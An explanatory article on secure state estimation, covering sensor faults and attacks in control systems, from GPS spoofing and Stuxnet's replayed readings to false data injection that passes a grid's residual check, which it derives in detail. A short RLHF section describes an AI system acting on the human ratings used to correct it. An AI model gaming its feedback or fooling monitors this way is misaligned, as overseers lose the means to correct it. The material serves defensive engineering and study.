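# Corrupted measurements in feedback loops: secure state estimation and human feedback for AI

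## Feedback loops, sensors and estimated states

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots all work this way, and all depend on accurate measurements. When a sensor is wrong, the loop works just as steadily as before but reduces the wrong difference. Control engineers have developed a body of theory, called secure state estimation, on how to work out what a system is doing when some of its sensors give false readings. A related problem has appeared in artificial intelligence, where developers train systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. A system trained this way can influence the judgements used to correct it.

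### The parts of a loop

The usual first example of a feedback loop is a heated house, and Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses it to name the parts. The house is the system under control, and its temperature is the quantity that matters. The furnace is the actuator, the device that can change that quantity. The thermometer in the thermostat is the sensor. The controller is the logic that compares the thermometer's reading with the set temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Heat leaking out of the house is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from its target.

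Many loops also have an estimator between the sensors and the controller. A simple thermostat doesn't need one because it acts directly on its reading. An aircraft or a power grid needs one because no sensor directly measures much of the information its controller depends on, so a computer has to infer it from the available readings.

Even in the house, the sensor reading can differ from the quantity of interest. In the chapter's example, a thermostat is set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while somebody in the study sits in the cold. The thermometer works perfectly but measures only the living room, when the occupants care about the temperature of the whole house.

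### State, and what readings reveal about it

The engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict the system's behaviour from then on. His later paper *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) described it more intuitively as the least information about the past needed to predict the past's effect on the future. For a moving car, position and speed are enough. For a room, the state has to include the temperature of the walls as well as the air, because warm walls go on heating the air after the heater stops.

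State estimation means working out these numbers from sensor readings and a model of the system. The standard linear model, as Tabuada and Shoukry (2019), in *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, write it, has two lines:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, u(t) is the input from the controller, and y(t) is the list of readings, one per sensor. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B describes how the input changes it, and C describes which parts or mixtures of the state the sensors measure. The last term, e(t), is the corruption. Its entry for each sensor is zero if the sensor is uncorrupted and can be any number if it is corrupted. The model does not specify how the false number got there. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical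 systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that an attacker may have tampered with the sensor itself or with the link that carries its signal, and the equations are the same either way. A corrupted channel is any path from the world to the controller whose readings can differ from the truth by more than ordinary random noise.

In a small example of the model, the outside air is at 0 degrees and the heater is off. At each step, the new air temperature is 0.7 times the old air temperature plus 0.2 times the old wall temperature, and the new wall temperature is 0.1 times the old air temperature plus 0.9 times the old wall temperature. The only sensor, a thermometer in the air, reads 20 degrees and then 17 degrees one step later. We can use these two readings to calculate the wall temperature, which no sensor measures. The air's own contribution to the second reading is 0.7 × 20 = 14 degrees,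 so the walls contributed the other 3 degrees and must have been at 3 / 0.2 = 15 degrees at the time of the first reading.

A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its readings over time. If the second quantity had been the temperature of a detached garage that exchanges no heat with the room, the system would not be observable, because no number of air readings would have revealed that temperature. A system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on has rank n, the number of quantities in the state. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector z satisfies Cz = 0, CAz = 0 and so on down the stack, so the states x and x + z produce identical readings forever. Tabuada and Shoukry remark that observability is equivalent to being able to correct zero corrupted sensors. Secure estimation therefore starts from observability, and tolerating even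 one corrupted sensor requires a stronger condition.

The room also shows how corruption spreads through an estimate. Suppose the second reading had been 18, one degree too high. The same arithmetic would put the walls at 4 / 0.2 = 20 degrees, so a one-degree error in the reading causes a five-degree error in the estimated state. An accurate third reading would raise suspicion, because it would be 15.0 degrees and the mistaken estimate predicts 16.6. Engineers call the difference between the received and predicted readings the residual, and they base alarms on it. But somebody who knows the model can make the third reading 16.6 too, so that the residual is zero.

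Practical estimators do this work continuously. Kalman's design runs a copy of the system's model alongside the system and corrects the copy by its prediction error. With x̂ for the estimate and K for the strength of the correction, the rule is

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + K(y(t) − Cx̂(t))

Subtracting this from the first line of the model gives the error of the estimate, x̃ = x − x̂:

x̃(t+1) = (A − KC)x̃(t) − Ke(t)

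If the readings are uncorrupted, the last term is zero, and with a suitable K any error in the starting guess shrinks toward zero. If a sensor has a constant error, the last term recurs at every step and the estimate settles on the wrong value. For example, if a room's state is a single number, with A = 0.9, and its thermometer reads 5 degrees low, the estimate ends up 4 degrees too low with K = 0.4 and 2.5 degrees too low with K = 0.1. The smaller K reduces the error because the estimator gives more weight to the model and less to the thermometer, but it also makes the estimator slower to register real changes that the model leaves out.

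### Why feedback removes disturbances and keeps sensor errors

The same trade-off governs the loop as a whole, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. Keep the outside air at 0 degrees on an ordinary day, and measure the heater's output by the number of degrees it adds to the room once temperatures have settled. The controller sets this output to k times the gap between the target r and the reading y, where k is the gain. A disturbance d adds to the room's temperature directly, and the thermometer has a constant error b, so that

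x = k(r − y) + d and y = x + b

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = k(r − x − b) + d. Collecting the terms in x on the left gives (1 + k)x = k(r − b) + d, and therefore

x = k(r − b)/(1 + k) + d/(1 + k)

The gain divides the disturbance by 1 + k, which is why feedback is used, but it does not reduce the sensor error b in the same way. The error appears only in the combination r − b, where r is the target, so a thermometer that reads 5 degrees low has exactly the same effect as raising the target by 5 degrees.

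With a gain of 99 and a target of 20, the undisturbed room settles at 19.8 degrees. A controller of this kind always stops a little short, and the Pearson chapter mentions the common remedy of setting the target slightly high. A 5-degree drop in the outside temperature lowers the room temperature by only 0.05 degrees, but a thermometer that reads 5 degrees low raises it from 19.8 to 24.75.

| Gain k | Room with no errors | Outside 5 degrees colder | Thermometer reads 5 degrees low |
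|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 99 | 19.8 | 19.75 | 24.75 |
| 999 | 19.98 | 19.975 | 24.975 |

Raising the gain helps the loop hold the target temperature when the thermometer is accurate, but it also increases the error caused by a false reading. The faulty thermometer shifts the room's temperature by 4.5 degrees at a gain of 9 and by 4.995 degrees at a gain of 999.

The controller also receives no signal that distinguishes the two problems. The reading is y = (kr + b + d)/(1 + k), which depends on b and d only through their sum. In the cold spell, the thermometer shows 19.75 and the heater runs at 24.75. Both values are the same with the faulty thermometer in mild weather, but the room is comfortable in the first case and 5 degrees too hot in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside this loop, such as a second thermometer or a record of the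 weather.

In his lecture notes *Feedback control systems*, Stephen Boyd reaches the same result for an electrically heated plate. He compares feedback with an open-loop controller, which uses no sensor and applies the power that should be right under the expected conditions. When the surroundings are 5°F colder than expected, the open-loop plate ends up 5°F too cold, and feedback with a gain of 10 cuts the error to 0.45°F. When the sensor is wrong, the open-loop plate does better, because it has no sensor, while the closed-loop plate takes on nearly all of the sensor's error. Textbook arguments for feedback tend to exclude sensor error at the start. The Pearson chapter's cruise-control example, in which feedback reduces the speed lost on a 1% slope from 5 mph to about 0.05 mph, explicitly assumes that the speedometer is exact.

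Engineers describe the two effects with two numbers, S and T. If P is the gain of the system and C is now the gain of the controller, S = 1/(1 + PC) is the share of a disturbance that remains after feedback, and T = PC/(1 + PC) is the share of a sensor error that reaches the controlled quantity. Åström (2019) stresses in *Feedback Fundamentals* that S + T = 1, so no choice of controller makes both small at once. In the heated room, S is 0.01 and T is 0.99.

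Designers can partly avoid this trade-off in systems that change over time, because S and T then take different values for slow and fast signals. Measurement noise tends to be fast, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on feedback design, so designers keep the gain high for slow signals and let it fall for fast ones. The loop then corrects for a cold afternoon but ignores rapid fluctuations in the thermometer reading. This doesn't help with a constant error of 5 degrees, because a constant error is the slowest possible signal and the designer has made T close to 1 for slow signals.

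### Noise, faults and deliberate corruption

That remedy works because random noise scatters readings on both sides of the truth. Other kinds of sensor error behave differently and need separate treatment. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of modelling noise as a bell curve centred on zero, with each step's noise independent of the last, and adds the attacker's signal as a separate term. Averaging helps because the noise is independent. If single readings are typically off by half a degree, the average of 100 is typically off by a twentieth of a degree, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

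A fault is a lasting error that nobody intended, such as a sensor that sticks, drifts or reads 5 degrees low. Averaging 100 readings that are all 5 degrees low reduces random noise but leaves the result 5 degrees low. A working sensor can also give misleading readings because of where it is placed. One of the Pearson chapter's authors had new ovens fitted against a wall with his thermostat on the other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so the heating stays off and his study gets cold. Nobody is directing this error, so the ovens warm the thermostat at dinner time whatever the state of the house, and an engineer who suspects them can check.

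An attacker has an aim and can choose each false reading based on how the system will respond. Averaging across sensors doesn't prevent this. If an attacker makes one of ten thermometers read 50 degrees low, the average falls by 5 degrees. Fawzi and colleagues explain why older methods for unreliable components fit this case badly. Robust control, the design of controllers that withstand imperfect models and outside disturbances, generally assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds, but an attacker can exceed them. Stochastic control assumes that errors follow a probability distribution, and an attacker has no reason to follow one. Fault detection usually computes a separate residual for each way the system might fail, and if an attacker may hold any 5 of 20 sensors, there are 15,504 possible sets to consider. Fawzi and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the size or pattern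 of the false readings and limit only the number of sensors an attacker holds. They also assume that this set stays fixed while the estimator works, because taking over a sensor is slow compared with reading one. This assumption is reasonable for hardware, and their results depend on it.

Corruption can also come from inside the loop, when the person responsible for control acts on the sensor instead of the process it measures. The Pearson chapter repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the man holding the thermometer under a cold tap, which kept the reading within his instructions.

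### Human judgement as the sensor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots and other AI systems, is a feedback loop in which human judgement replaces the thermometer. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, score the system's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Because people cannot judge every output that training requires, developers usually fit a second model to predict the ratings, and a training algorithm then adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score higher. The loop controls the AI system's behaviour, with the rating as the reading, the fitted model as roughly the estimator, and the training algorithm as the controller. A consistent error in the ratings behaves much like the thermometer's 5 degrees. If raters favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, training makes the system more confident,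 and collecting more ratings of the same kind only measures that preference more precisely. Unlike the heater, which affects the thermometer only by warming the room, the AI system acts directly on its own sensor, because the rater reads its output.

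## How real sensors have been deceived

The man at the nitroglycerin factory who held his thermometer under a cold tap corrupted the reading at its source. In a modern plant, a reading passes through more steps. A transducer turns a physical quantity, such as pressure, into an electrical signal, and electronics turn the signal into a number. A communication link carries the number to a controller, where software corrects it for the instrument's known errors, acts on it and sends it to an operator's screen.

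### Where false readings enter

Holding a flame to a temperature sensor changes the temperature itself, and a working sensor reports it accurately. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* separates this from interference with the hardware, where an outside signal disturbs the electronics but the measured quantity stays the same. For example, electromagnetic waves can change what a microphone records when the sound in the room has not changed. In another class of attack, the attacker sends false messages over the digital link to a receiver that cannot check who sent them. Anyone who controls the software can change the instrument's calibration, the stored numbers or the picture on the screen. A false picture misleads only the people watching the screen, while a false number at an earlier point can mislead them and also cause the automatic controls to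 act wrongly.

Engineers can protect the link with cryptography. Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, and authentication lets the receiver check that the message came from the right device and was not altered. Both protect the signal only after the transducer has produced it. If a flame heats a sensor to 90 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, the link delivers the number 90 securely, and the controller can confirm that it came from that sensor. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues make the same point in *Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems* about vehicles and other computer-controlled machines, whose parts may encrypt everything they exchange and still act on a false physical signal. Cryptography on the link also does not protect against malicious software on the controller, which can act after the message has arrived.

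### Wheel-speed sensors on a laboratory bench

Shoukry and colleagues chose a sensor that sits exposed underneath a car and measures wheel speed for the anti-lock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels from locking, because a locked wheel grips the road less well than a turning one. A toothed metal ring turns with the wheel in front of a magnet, and the sensor detects a magnetic field that rises and falls as the teeth pass. The brake computer compares each wheel's speed with the car's and eases the brake on any wheel that seems about to lock.

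The researchers placed a thin coil between the ring and the sensor. In a crude version of the attack, the coil added its own field to the real one, which made the reading wrong but did not let the researchers choose the false speed. In a more advanced version, their device measured the real field, cancelled it and produced an artificial one. The device was itself a feedback loop, with the wheel's true signal as the disturbance and the false speed as the target.

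To test the attack, the researchers mounted two production sensors from a Mazda on a single ring turned by a motor and targeted only one of them. The untouched sensor gave the true speed, while the other gave almost exactly the speed the researchers had chosen. They built this version only for the simpler type of sensor. The newer type combines three sensing elements, and they expected that attacking it would require three such loops at once.

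This experiment involved no car, and the loss of control happened only in a simulation. In the simulation, a driver brakes on a patch of ice while the attack makes the right rear wheel appear to have stopped. The brake computer receives a speed of zero for that wheel, which is still turning, and applies no brake to it. The other three wheels slow down and the car slides off the road. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) includes this work among the "real-world examples" that motivate its theory, though only the false speed reading was physical.

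### A yacht steered by false positions

A GPS receiver calculates its position and the time from radio signals sent by satellites more than 20,000 km away. The signals are so weak on arrival that a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns them out so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits so that it reports a false one. Because a GPS signal is a message, a receiver could in principle use cryptography to check who sent it. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS signals are unpredictable by design and therefore resist counterfeiting. The civil signals they studied were unencrypted, carried no authentication and followed a published specification.

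In June 2013, Humphreys's group at the University of Texas tested GPS spoofing aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. According to UT Austin, they wanted to find out how hard such an attack would be at sea and how easily the bridge instruments could reveal it. They sent counterfeit signals to the ship's GPS antennas from equipment on board. A separate antenna kept receiving the real signals, so the researchers always knew the true position.

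The captain was following a set line and correcting for wind and current. The researchers made the displayed position drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if an ocean current were pushing the ship off its line, and the captain steered against the drift. The display stayed within 200 metres of the line while the ship moved away in the direction opposite to the false drift. At that rate, an error of 200 metres builds up in about seven minutes. The researchers then raised the drift to 2 metres per second until the ship was 700 metres off, and held it on a parallel track. Like the faulty thermometer in the heated room, the false position shifted the target, so accurate steering took the ship to the wrong place.

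The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* points out that the captain and crew knew what was going to happen, but they were out of sight of land and the course changes were too slight for them to detect.

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector that raises an alarm when the residual is too large. It predicts the ship's position by dead reckoning, working forward from the last known position using heading and speed. The yacht's speed log wasn't working, so they assumed a steady 15 knots. Currents also carry a ship away from its predicted position, so the alarm threshold has to allow for them. The slow drift stayed below the threshold until the ship had left its 200-metre corridor. They ran the detector with five starting times, and in four of the runs it caught the faster drift before the ship was 700 metres off.

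Such a detector is more useful when the ship can safely stray further off course. The researchers calculated that the worst attack would probably go unnoticed if straying 400 metres is already dangerous, but would almost certainly trigger the alarm in time if the ship can safely stray 7 km.

Bhatti and Humphreys compare the trial with an accident that involved no attacker. In June 1995 the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and the crew and the autopilot kept using the displayed position while the ship drifted 31 km off its track. Near Nantucket the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. They still trusted the display when a lookout saw blue and white water ahead, and minutes later the ship ran aground.

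After the accident, a second GPS unit and clearer warnings of a lost GPS signal became standard. These measures deal with a loose cable, but they don't help against spoofing. A spoofed receiver still has a signal, so it doesn't trigger the warning, and a second receiver on the same ship picks up the same counterfeit. The two units then make a common-cause error, in which one cause misleads several sensors together.

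### GPS interference with aircraft

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their paper, they knew of no confirmed case of malicious GPS spoofing. Hunt (2026) reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that interference became a serious problem for aircraft and ships after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Armed forces transmit the interfering signals mainly to stop drones and missiles, but airliners that pass near a conflict also receive them.

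Hunt cites a 2026 guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration that describes the effects of false GPS signals. The aircraft's position on the cockpit map can jump miles from its true path, and an aircraft waiting on the runway can appear to be somewhere else. The ground-warning system may also pick up the false signal and warn pilots to pull up when they are at a safe height. The aircraft's clocks and weather radar use GPS too, so one false signal can disturb several instruments at once. A commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes silence the ground warnings, disconnect the clocks from GPS and navigate by transmitters on the ground.

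These crews reject the false reading, while the yacht's captain steered by it. In WTOP News' *Pilotos de avión alertan de un fenómeno cada vez más común* (2026), Ron Hay, head of the international federation of airline pilots' associations, says pilots recognise spoofing because neither the map nor the time matches. The researchers on the yacht had made their false drift resemble the effect of a real current. A military transmitter aimed at drones doesn't fit its false signals to an airliner's route, so the effects are probably easier to notice.

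Interference can still be dangerous after a crew recognises it. A pilot who has silenced the ground warning will not hear it when the ground really is close, and Hay fears that repeated false alarms will teach crews to distrust the system. Interference was part of a wider emergency in the December 2024 crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft in Kazakhstan, which killed 38 people. The pilots lost GPS and received warnings to pull up while trying to land in fog, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). The interference kept them from landing at their planned airport, but it was not the main cause of the crash.

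Latvia's air navigation service has recorded a steep rise in GPS interference in the country's airspace, according to the Latvian news report *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (bb.lv, 2026).

| Period | Cases of GPS interference in Latvian airspace |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 |
| 2023 | 342 |
| 2024 | 820 |
| 2025 | 1,276 |
| January–April 2026 | 379 |

The 2026 figure is 5% lower than in the same months of 2025. The service thinks the interference is most likely connected with Russia's war against Ukraine. Latvia's civil aviation agency says flights remain safe because aircraft carry several navigation systems. According to Mondo, Finland had 1,704 reported cases in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026. These totals don't separate jamming from spoofing, so we can't tell from them how many crews saw a false position and how many lost GPS. The Latvian figures also leave out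 ships. Benoit Figuet, a researcher in Zurich who tracks the problem, told Hunt he estimates that interference affects about 900 flights a day worldwide, but this is not an official count.

### Recorded readings at Natanz

Stuxnet inserted false readings inside the controller. It was malicious software written to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It became publicly known in 2010, but somebody had submitted a copy of its earliest known version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, analyses that version. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the control-systems specialist Langner (2013), examines both the early and the later attack.

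The centrifuges spun uranium gas at very low pressure, and any rise in pressure strained their rotors. They also broke down often. Iran therefore used a protection system that shut off failing machines and released excess gas, and the early version of Stuxnet infected this system's controllers. The malware first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. During the attack, it closed valves so that pressure would build up, and replayed the recording in a loop. The recorded readings went to the plant's own control program, the control room's screens and any automatic alarms. The control program kept running but had no abnormal reading to respond to, and the malware also blocked its commands.

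A replay on the main controller was not enough to deceive the whole plant, because separate control loops also used the pressure. Each stage of centrifuges had its own small pressure controller, which opened a relief valve when its sensor showed too much pressure. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the attackers changed the calibration of these sensors so that any signal registered as normal pressure and the small controllers kept the valves shut.

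The two analyses differ on what the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues found that the code was prepared for pressure to reach five times its normal level, which could seriously damage the equipment and turn the gas solid. Langner infers from how closely the code monitored the centrifuges that the attackers wanted to avoid a sudden disaster, which Iranian engineers would have investigated. On his reading, the attackers meant to make the rotors wear out and break early.

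The later version attacked the speed of the rotors, and many accounts wrongly combine it with the replay. Langner explains that instead of playing back a recording, this version suspended the normal control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, any screen that showed the stored values would have looked normal. While the stored values were frozen, the malware raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection, and the malware could not have altered what they heard.

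Nobody has established how much damage the replay attack did. A report by the Institute for Science and International Security, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The early version had stopped spreading by then, so the timing fits the rotor-speed attack better. Ordinary breakdowns could also have been the cause, since officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the centrifuge failure rate at up to 10% a year. The code shows what operators would have seen during the replay attack, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the attack ran successfully at Natanz.

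### Attacks on power grids

An attacker can also damage a plant without falsifying its sensors. In January 2000, somebody broke into the controllers of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and used the valves to release a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. Fawzi and colleagues, who cite this case alongside Stuxnet as a real attack on a control system, say the attacker gave false commands to the valves and did not need false readings.

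The power grid is a common example in the theory of false data injection because its control centres rely on an estimated state. However, none of the field incidents described here was an attack on a grid's state estimator, and neither Fawzi and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues name a confirmed one. The closest example is a 2012 study, cited by Bhatti and Humphreys, of whether GPS spoofing could mislead phasor measurement units, which use GPS time to synchronise electrical measurements across a grid. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because if the injected readings agree with one another, the estimator raises no alarm and operators may have no reason to investigate.

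## False data that pass a consistency check

A grid control centre receives more readings than it needs to work out the grid's state, so it can check them against one another. For example, the power flowing into a junction has to equal the power flowing out, and a broken meter usually makes the readings fail to balance. An attacker can get past this check by altering several meters together so that the readings still balance.

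### Estimating the state of a power grid

In a power grid, a bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. The state of the grid is the size and angle of the voltage at every bus. The angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Power flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ. Most meters measure this power, so the control centre has to calculate the angles from it.

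Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a common simplification called the DC power flow model. It treats the angles as the whole state and every power reading as a weighted sum of angles. (The name is misleading, because the grid still carries alternating current.) The model is

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n unknown angles, z lists the m readings, and H holds the weights, which depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. This is the reading equation y = Cx + e from the earlier model at a single moment, except that e is now only the meters' ordinary random error. We write the attacker's additions separately, as a.

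With more readings than unknowns, no state fits all the noisy readings exactly. The control centre chooses the state x̂ that makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible, and gives accurate meters more weight than inaccurate ones. This is the least-squares estimate, and it has an exact formula:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a table of weights, one per meter, each equal to 1 divided by the variance of that meter's error. The control centre then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if its size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold can't be zero because random error always leaves some residual. Engineers choose a false alarm rate they will accept, say 5%, and set τ so that random error alone triggers the alarm at that rate.

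### Two pipes and their total

In a smaller example, two water pipes join. Each pipe has a meter, and a third meter measures the total flow. The flows in the two pipes are the state, so n = 2 and m = 3. If the true flows are 10 and 20, accurate meters read (10, 20, 30).

Suppose an attacker changes only the first reading, from 10 to 16. The first two meters now add up to 36, but the third reads 30. If all three meters are equally accurate, the least-squares formula becomes

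x̂₁ = (2z₁ − z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (2z₂ − z₁ + z₃)/3

and gives estimated flows of 14 and 18. With those flows the meters should read (14, 18, 32), so the residuals are 2, 2 and −2, and their squares add up to 12. If the meters' random errors have a standard deviation of 1, random error alone pushes this sum above 3.84 in 5% of checks and above 12 in about one check in 1,900. The alarm goes off. The three residuals are equally large, so they don't reveal which meter is wrong, and finding the false sensor takes more redundancy than noticing that there is one.

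Suppose the attacker also raises the total by 6, so that the meters read (16, 20, 36). The estimated flows are 16 and 20, and the predicted readings match the received ones, so the residual is zero. The estimate for the first pipe is wrong by 6 units, compared with 4 in the case that set off the alarm. Accurate meters would give the same readings if the first pipe carried 16, so no calculation on the three numbers can distinguish the attack from accurate readings.

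### Why the residual stays the same

The second attack works because the attacker added what the meters would have added if the state had changed. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to put into the estimate, and let the additions to the readings be a = Hc. The control centre receives z + Hc and calculates

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

so the estimate moves by exactly c. The new residual is

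(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In the pipe example c = (6, 0) and a = (6, 0, 6).

Liu and colleagues' proof holds for any size of c and any value of τ. If the original readings pass the check, the altered readings pass it too, so lowering the threshold doesn't expose the attack. The attacker needs to know only H, not the current state. The altered readings also keep the normal random disagreement between the meters. Power engineers already had methods for handling several related bad readings at once, but these methods begin with the same residual test, which doesn't detect this attack.

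An attacker who can't reach all the necessary meters may still exploit the alarm's tolerance for random error. If the first pipe's meter reads 13 and the others still read 20 and 30, the squared residual is 3, which is below the alarm threshold of 3.84. The estimated flows are then 12 and 19 instead of 10 and 20. Liu and colleagues call this a generalized attack. They prove that when the attacker's meters don't permit an exact attack, the error has an upper limit proportional to the unused tolerance. A lower threshold does help against this attack, but it causes more false alarms.

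### How many meters the attacker needs

An attacker who controls k of the m meters has to find a nonzero error c that leaves the other m − k readings unchanged. That gives m − k equations in n unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution if there are fewer equations than unknowns. Controlling any set of more than m − n meters is therefore enough. In the pipe example, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attacker who controls only the meters on the two pipes can produce readings of (16, 14, 30), which pass the check without a change to the total.

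In a large grid, this guarantee applies only to an attacker who controls most of the meters, roughly 820 of 1,122 in a model with 300 buses. An attacker who chooses the meters carefully needs far fewer, because each bus connects directly to only a few others, so most entries of H are zero. Liu and colleagues measured how many meters such an attacker needs in simulations of five standard research models, the IEEE test systems, which have 9 to 300 buses.

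| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus model | Meters altered, out of 1,122 |
|---|---|
| Any undetected error | 4 |
| A chosen error in one angle, with no other angle changed | Fewer than 40, and typically about 10 |
| A chosen error in one angle, with others free to change | At most 27 |
| Chosen errors in ten angles, with no other angle changed | 55 to 140 |

Four meters were enough in all five models. For example, changing the angle at a bus at the end of a single line changes only four readings: the power entering the grid at that bus, the power entering at the neighbouring bus, and the flow at each end of the line between them. A computer took about a tenth of a second to find such a set of meters in the largest model.

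Attackers who had to use randomly chosen meters did much worse. With 30% of the meters, they could construct an undetected attack in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus model, but in only about 10% on the 118-bus model. They usually needed more than 60% of the meters to put a specific error into a specific angle.

By the same algebra, a defender who wants to rule out every undetected attack must protect enough meters to determine the state by themselves, which takes at least n meters. Any error c then changes at least one protected reading, and the attacker cannot supply that change. If the protected meters can't determine the state, some error c leaves all their readings unchanged. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) finds the same minimum for a 14-bus model with 17 meters. The model has 13 unknown angles,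 because the fourteenth is the reference, and stopping every undetected attack meant protecting 13 meters. Protecting 3 was enough to stop attackers who could alter at most two meters, the size of the smallest undetected attack in that model. In Liu and colleagues' 14-bus model, which had meters on every bus and every line, the smallest undetected attack altered four meters.

These numbers apply to an attacker who knows H and can change the chosen readings, and Liu and colleagues admit that both conditions are hard to meet. The layout of a grid changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice that an estimate looks wrong, and the harm depends on how they use the estimate. In a 2009 version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter warned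 that the attack could have catastrophic effects even if it was difficult to carry out. By 2011 they had concluded that such attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

### Readings over time

The grid's residual check tests the readings from each moment separately. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this a static monitor. They compare it with a dynamic monitor, which also uses the equations for how the state changes, so it can test each reading against earlier ones.

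Suppose the first pipe drains a tank, so its flow falls by 10% every minute, while the second pipe's flow stays at 20. The true readings are (10, 20, 30), then (9, 20, 29), then (8.1, 20, 28.1). An attacker who sends (16, 20, 36) every minute always passes the static check. A dynamic monitor detects the attack at the second reading, because a flow of 16 should have fallen to 14.4. To pass this test too, the attacker has to send (14.4, 20, 34.4) and then (12.96, 20, 32.96). The amounts added to the first and third readings shrink from 6 to 5.4 to 4.86, at the same rate as the first pipe's flow.

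An unattacked system that started with 16 units in the first pipe would give exactly these readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that, in general, an attack is undetectable exactly when the same readings could have come from an unattacked system in some starting state. The monitor has only the readings, so if it raised an alarm for the attacked system, it would raise the same alarm for the unattacked one. If no starting state could have produced the readings without an attack, the monitor can rule out normal operation.

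In the linear model of the first section, a system that starts in state x₀ gives readings of CAᵗx₀ after t steps, leaving out the controller's inputs, which the monitor knows. Adding a(t) to those readings makes them match a system that started in x₀ + c if

a(t) = CAᵗc at every step t

This condition has the same form as a = Hc, with H replaced by the stack of C, CA, CA² and so on, which determines whether a system is observable. An attacker facing a static monitor has to satisfy only the condition for the present moment and can choose a new c each time. If the monitor is dynamic, the attacker has to satisfy all the conditions with a single c.

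The extra conditions make trusted meters much more useful. Suppose the defender protects only the meter on the total. A static monitor still accepts (16, 14, 30). But the protected meter reads 30 and then 29. Only the first pipe's flow changes, so the drop of 1 must be 10% of that flow. The defender can therefore work out from this one meter that the true flows are 10 and 20. Flows of 16 and 14 would have reduced the total to 28.4.

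Pasqualetti and colleagues found the same effect in the 14-bus grid model. An attacker who alters four power meters can evade a static monitor. If engineers can trust one generator's rotor-angle reading, a dynamic monitor can detect any alteration of the other meters, no matter how many the attacker controls, because the history of that angle determines the whole state. The result depends on an accurate model of how the grid changes over time and on costly protection for the trusted reading.

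Whether an undetected error lasts depends on the system. In the draining pipe, it falls from 6 units to 0.7 after 20 minutes. In an unstable system, where small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them, the error grows too. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied attackers who try to destabilise a system by corrupting some of its sensors, while a Kalman-type estimator and a failure detector process the readings.

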